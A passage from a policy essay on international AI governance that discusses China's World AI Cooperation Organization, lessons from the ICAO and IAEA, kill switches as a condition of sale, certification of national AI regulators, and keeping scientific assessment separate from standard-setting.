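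Chatham House admits that this could not bind the United States or China. It also compares the approach to the climate panel, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The last two comparisons are generous, because WHO and ICAO members must follow certain rules or formally opt out of them, and nobody proposes such a requirement here. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, so a new Secretary-General couldn't abolish it but could give it little attention.

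Kerry and colleagues make a stronger argument for leaving authority dispersed. They compare AI governance to the internet, which nobody governs as a whole and which reroutes data when a connection fails. They see overlapping efforts as natural experiments, some of which will fail while others do better than expected. But the internet's networks can exchange data only because they all use the same basic protocols. The AI bodies have no equivalent, and even two scientific reports with the same chair define "loss of control" differently. A dispersed system still needs some agreed definitions and reporting formats, and someone has to bring the bodies together to write them.

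### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO's stated task is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

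These aims are so broad that they overlap with the work of nearly every other body, and it is unclear from them whether WAICO will train officials, write standards or test models. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. They thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

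China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. The agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a framework centred on the UN and mentions WAICO as a Chinese contribution. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the report, and many contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. But WAICO will be independent of the UN, and its 29 founders are about 15% of the UN's membership. The day after the signing, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, as UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reported.

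WAICO and the UN are most likely to compete over training and technical help, because a ministry can take only so many courses and may adopt the standards of whoever teaches them. Some participants in the July discussion also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, AI and minerals, would together encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. So far, countries don't seem to have to choose between the two groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

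If WAICO publishes its test methods and lets outsiders use them, it could add to the UN's work even with few members. But if it develops standards that only its members accept, companies will have to meet two sets of requirements.

### What the aviation and nuclear agencies combine

Supporters of a central body most often cite the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because each has several connected tasks. ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member states. Experts draft its safety standards, and a council of elected states adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A country that doesn't follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO also audits whether each country's aviation authority can supervise its airlines, and helps those that can't. It can't ground a plane, but other countries can refuse to let an airline land if its home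 authority can't supervise it.

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries aren't using it to make weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains how its 178 members share power. Of the 35 seats on its board, 13 are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the whole membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Inspectors report to the board, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The agency can't impose sanctions itself. Its technical help gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join and accept inspections.

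Even this system has serious limits. In 2002, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, and inspectors confirmed a violation only afterwards. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but its inspections couldn't preserve the deal once the United States no longer wanted it. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

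| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear energy | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have something stable to check | Aircraft and maintenance records | Material they can measure and seal | Test results that vary with the tester; models that anyone with the weights can copy |
| Others can exclude a rule-breaker | Countries control landing rights | Suppliers can withhold fuel and equipment | Services cross borders over the internet, and published models are hard to recall |
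| Leading powers want the system | The United States hosted the founding conference | Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear-armed states | The United States rejects global governance |
| The technology changes slowly | Aircraft fly for decades | Reactors run for decades | Capabilities change within months |

Controlling inputs is also harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The cost of enriching uranium has not fallen nearly as fast. At the estimated rate, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, and an agency that watched only the largest computing centres would soon miss such models.

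Kerry and colleagues also point out that AI combines wide usefulness with security risks. Electricity is useful for almost everything but didn't create immediate security risks, while nuclear energy did create them but has few uses. The IAEA can offer a country a reactor and monitor its fuel, but an AI agency that shared an advanced model for medical research might also be sharing a tool for designing a weapon or breaking into computers.

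Governments could create a way to exclude rule-breakers more easily than they could create the other missing conditions. When Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked in Bridgetown whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. If enough countries required such a switch, or made safety tests a condition of market access as Macron suggested, they would have something like control over landing rights. They would have to act together, because a country like Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power by itself.

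An international body could then audit national AI regulators the way ICAO audits national aviation authorities. Wasil and colleagues mention proposals for an institution that would certify these regulators. For example, it might confirm that the British institute tests models competently, and Barbados could then accept the British results without testing the models itself. No foreign inspector would need to see a company's weights. This matters because the United States once rejected a method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' confidential information. That convention still has no inspections, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

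This arrangement would centralise only one narrow task. Cihon and colleagues also consider a body for a limited group of high-risk uses, and think a well-designed one could be valuable. They mainly warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, since it would be hard to replace. A small certification body that governments must renew every few years would carry less of this risk than an organisation covering all of AI.

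### Whether to separate science, politics and standards

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and distinguishes bodies that establish what scientists know from bodies that help governments agree on a response. The main reason to separate them is to keep the scientific work independent. The UN Panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. If one organisation both assessed the evidence and had to win votes for a safety standard, its managers would have a reason to soften any finding that a powerful member disliked.

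Separate bodies can also work at different speeds. The Panel could publish its brief on the OpenAI incident quickly, but a standard takes longer because it needs to last for years and its drafters have to answer objections. Assessing risks, writing standards and negotiating also take different skills. A biologist who can judge whether a model would help an attacker may not know how to write a requirement that an auditor can check.

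Separation has a drawback, though, because a finding can be accurate, clear and prompt without anyone having to act on it. The Panel's finding about human oversight is one example. A single organisation could tell its own standards staff to respond. This is the best argument for a central body, but it supports only connecting the tasks, which governments have done before without merging them.

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to reassess their controls on ozone-depleting substances at least every four years, using the available science. They must convene expert panels to report on the evidence at least a year before each reassessment. The scientists don't negotiate, and governments can leave the controls unchanged, but governments must consider whether to change them. The treaty still encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for years because damage to the climate was outside its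 purpose. A review therefore also has to look at effects on subjects that other bodies handle.

Four years would be too long for AI. The UN's Panel already reports to the Dialogue every year. Governments could add a deadline for deciding whether to change anything in response.
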